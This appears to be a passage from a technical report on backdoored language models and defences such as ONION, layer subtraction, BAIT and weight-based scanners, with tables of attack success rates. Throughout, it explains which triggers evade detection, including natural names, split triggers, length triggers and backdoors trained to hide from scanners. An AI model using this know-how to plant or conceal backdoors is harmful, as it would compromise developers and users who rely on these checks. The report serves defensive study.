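| Inserted rare word | 98 / 1 | 95 / 4 | 97 / 2 | 94 / 3 |
| Sentence structure | 93 / 4 | 58 / 47 | unclear / 4 | 58 / 35 |
| Choice of synonyms | 94 / 4 | 53 / 42 | 93 / 5 | 61 / 41 |
| No trigger | 88 / 12 | 52 / 48 | 86 / 17 | 51 / 47 |

(The last attack plants examples close in meaning to the inputs it targets. The unclear value is printed as 3%, probably a misprint, because the defended chatbot's outputs matched the malicious replies about as little as under the other attacks.)

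The backward score worked almost as well on dialogue as on translation. Comparing the outputs directly did worse on dialogue. With inserted words, its false alarm rate rose from 2% on translation to 21% on dialogue.

The argument about fixed replies does not fully explain the dialogue results, because only the translation attacks used one fixed output. The poisoned dialogue data contained 134,436 different malicious replies, all real subtitle lines that had followed the same message, so many must have fitted the conversation. Part of the signal may come from the trigger, since a rare word is hard to predict from any reply and deleting it raises the probability of the message. Scoring triggered messages with their normal replies would show how large this part is.

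Even a low false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 messages contain a trigger, the defence would wrongly flag about 200 ordinary messages at a 2% rate and about 1,700 at 17%. It only edits a flagged message before the chatbot answers, so the harm from each mistake may be small. The computing required could be a bigger problem, because checking every word of a 200-word conversation means generating 201 replies.

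The method needs only the chatbot's replies and a clean backward model, so in principle it works with any architecture and against poison from any training stage. However, the chatbots in the experiments had unusually strong backdoors because a third of their training examples were poisoned. The experiments also didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker would presumably choose malicious replies that suit the conversation, like those of the toxic chatbot used to attack BART and BlenderBot.

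### Why ONION misses ordinary names

ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text and the perplexity $p_i$ without word *i*, and removes the word if

$$p_0 - p_i > T$$

for some threshold *T*. The perplexities come from a separate language model, usually the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes. ONION therefore does not depend on the chatbot's architecture, and it can clean training data or incoming messages.

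Filtering words by perplexity works well against nonsense words. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a total loss of 40, so its perplexity is e⁴, or 55. A nonsense word might add 18 to the loss, partly by making the next word harder to predict, which raises the perplexity to e^(58/11), or 195. Deleting the nonsense word therefore lowers the perplexity by 140, well above a threshold of 100.

In Chen and colleagues' poisoned translation data, a surname instead replaced "him" or "her". In the same ten-word sentence, the surname might raise the total loss from 40 to 46, giving a perplexity of 99. But deleting the surname leaves a verb without an object. If the other nine words then have a total loss of 42, the perplexity rises to 106, so ONION would keep the surname.

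On the English-German data, ONION detected 6 of 282 triggers with a threshold of 50 and 3 of 165 with a threshold of 100, about 2% in both cases. A lower threshold would not have helped much if deleting the name often raises the perplexity. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of trigger to get past fluency checks, so their test is one of the few in which the attacker prepared for the defence.

ONION also struggles to detect triggers that are whole sentences. *RAP* (2021) points out that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes a text's perplexity, so there is no odd word to find.

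The same nonsense word is also harder to detect in a long conversation. Adding it to a 100-word conversation with a total loss of 400 raises the perplexity only from 55 to 63. A threshold that works for single sentences would miss it, so a developer would have to check each message separately or use a lower threshold for longer texts.

### Subtracting an earlier layer of the network

Tong and colleagues, who planted split triggers in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, also proposed a defence that changes how the chatbot chooses its words. A transformer normally picks the next token using the output of its final layer, but the same calculation can turn an earlier layer's output into probabilities too. The defence compares the final layer with one of the last eight, choosing the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each possible token *w* roughly as

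$$\log q_{\text{final}}(w) - E(t)\,\log q_{\text{earlier}}(w)$$

where *E*(*t*) shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. (The published formula puts *E*(*t*) in a place where it would cancel out, so this version follows the description in the text.) The defence also rules out tokens to which the final layer gives too low a probability.

The backdoor made the chatbot refuse harmless requests with a fixed sentence. Suppose that at the start of a reply, the final layer gives the refusal's first word a probability of 0.55 and a normal first word 0.40, while the earlier layer gives them 0.35 and 0.05. Each word's score is the natural log of its final-layer probability divided by its earlier-layer probability. The scores are therefore 0.45 and 2.08, and the chatbot begins a normal reply. It is then likely to continue normally, so the defence can fade out after a few words. An early version without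 fading lowered the quality of ordinary replies.

This works only if the refusal is already fairly likely in the earlier layer. If that layer had given both words a probability of 0.05, the refusal would have scored 2.40 and been chosen. Tong and colleagues recognise that a layer too early in the network may not yet show the backdoor, but they did not measure where in the network it appears.

They tested three kinds of trigger, each split over two user messages: rare words, names placed before the messages, and strings found by an automatic search. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR (%) across poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

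| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | Subtracting a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare words | 96.4–99.2 | 1.4–1.7 | 10.3–29.6 |
| Mistral, names | 85.1–97.6 | 49.8–55.2 | 12.5–31.5 |
| Mistral, searched strings | 79.5–99.7 | 0–11.8 | 0.35–2.5 |
| Llama 3, rare words | 75.0–99.7 | 6.8–70.8 | 10.7–17.1 |
| Llama 3, names | 62.9–89.7 | 46.1–54.6 | 2.9–7.4 |
| Llama 3, searched strings | 64.8–85.2 | 26.8–31.1 | 11.3–19.1 |

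The best result, highlighted in the abstract, was an ASR of 0.35%, but in most settings the ASR stayed above 10%. ONION did better in 6 of the 18 settings, including every test of rare words on Mistral. The new defence had its clearest advantage against names, where ONION again did poorly because names read naturally.

ONION's weakest result, 70.8%, is partly due to the model. At that poisoning rate, Llama 3 had learned the backdoor badly and gave the refusal on about 36% of clean inputs, which contain no trigger words for ONION to delete.

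A second existing defence, BKI, looks for words that strongly affect the model's internal state. It hardly lowered the ASR. Tong and colleagues say this is because neither half of the trigger has much effect alone. That explains the result only partly, because deleting one half of a complete trigger should usually stop the refusal, at least on Mistral, where a single half rarely caused a refusal.

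Subtracting an earlier layer's output adds little computation, because the network produces that output anyway. Cleaning the training data with ONION or BKI would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning, so Tong and colleagues applied both only to the test messages.

How much the defence harms ordinary replies is less clear. Tong and colleagues call the harm marginal on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10. But the only gap they state, less than one point, is between the defended Llama 3 and Mistral, so it mixes the effect of the defence with the difference between the models. The ASR may also overstate how well the defence works. An attack counts as successful only if the reply closely resembles the fixed refusal, so a garbled reply would count as a successful defence.

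The defence needs access to the network's inner layers, so it cannot be used with most commercial services. It could in principle be used with other transformers and training stages, but Tong and colleagues tested only two decoder-only models, both fine-tuned with LoRA. They did not test it against an adaptive attacker or a backdoor that produces varied replies. Varied insults could begin with many different words, so changing the first few might not prevent them.

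### Scanning a chat model for an unknown trigger

Before using a downloaded model, a developer can scan it for backdoors by searching for the trigger, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 2.7 × 10¹³ three-token triggers, too many to try. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, reduce the search by starting with promising single tokens and extending them one token at a time. They also compare each candidate with a small set of clean examples for the suspected target, to exclude words naturally associated with that target. This method suits a classifier, which has a short list of labels, but a chatbot has no such list of possible replies.

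BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the malicious reply. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts and forces the reply to begin with a particular token, trying each token in the vocabulary in turn. After most first tokens, the model continues differently for each prompt. If the token begins a fixed malicious reply, however, the model tends to complete that reply whatever the prompt.

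The mixture calculation from the beginning of the report suggests when this defence should work. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training replies are the attacker's fixed sentence, and only 10 clean replies begin with the same word. About 99% of the replies that begin with that word are then the attacker's. A model that fitted its data perfectly would still continue normally, because the prompt contains no trigger, but real models seem to rely on the opening word as well. If 9,000 clean replies begin with that word, the attacker's share falls to 10% and the signal should be much weaker.

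According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models of eight designs, with six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning a poisoned model scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time. Earlier methods averaged about 0.61. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that the tests included three closed OpenAI models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

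Some of the backdoors needed two triggers at once. In principle, these are no harder for BAIT to detect, because it never looks for the trigger. It could therefore avoid the thousands of topic pairs that a search for split triggers would have to cover. But BAIT needs a fixed reply, and a backdoor that produces varied insults has no single sentence to find. The attacks in the TrojAI report were standard types not designed to evade BAIT, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor triggered by input length.

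Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models memorising their poisoned training data. It prompts the suspect model to reproduce pieces of that data, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies more than a fixed sentence, the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models.

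Topics are harder to recover this way than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a series of novels. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A separate score based on the model's internal activations ranked this text second of the 512. A scanner could therefore combine the two methods, but here it would still have found only the general topic.

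A scanner may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Position mattered a great deal in the translation models, so this may not hold for every kind of model or attack. Once a scanner has found candidate triggers, a developer can screen messages for them. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) does this by training the poisoned model to name its own trigger and using a second model to look for similar text in users' prompts.

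Another option is to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that used the internal activations of deliberately backdoored models to detect imminent bad behaviour, with an AUC above 99% and without needing examples of the trigger. The paper warns that backdoors trained to evade such classifiers, or backdoors in other model families, might not show the same signs.

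*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested adaptive attacks on a scanner that computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The scanner ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small decoder-only models, SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium, but adaptive attacks defeated it. In eight models trained with a penalty to hide the backdoor, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner examines, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A developer could still check the top candidate from each place by running the model, but would have to test many harmless words.
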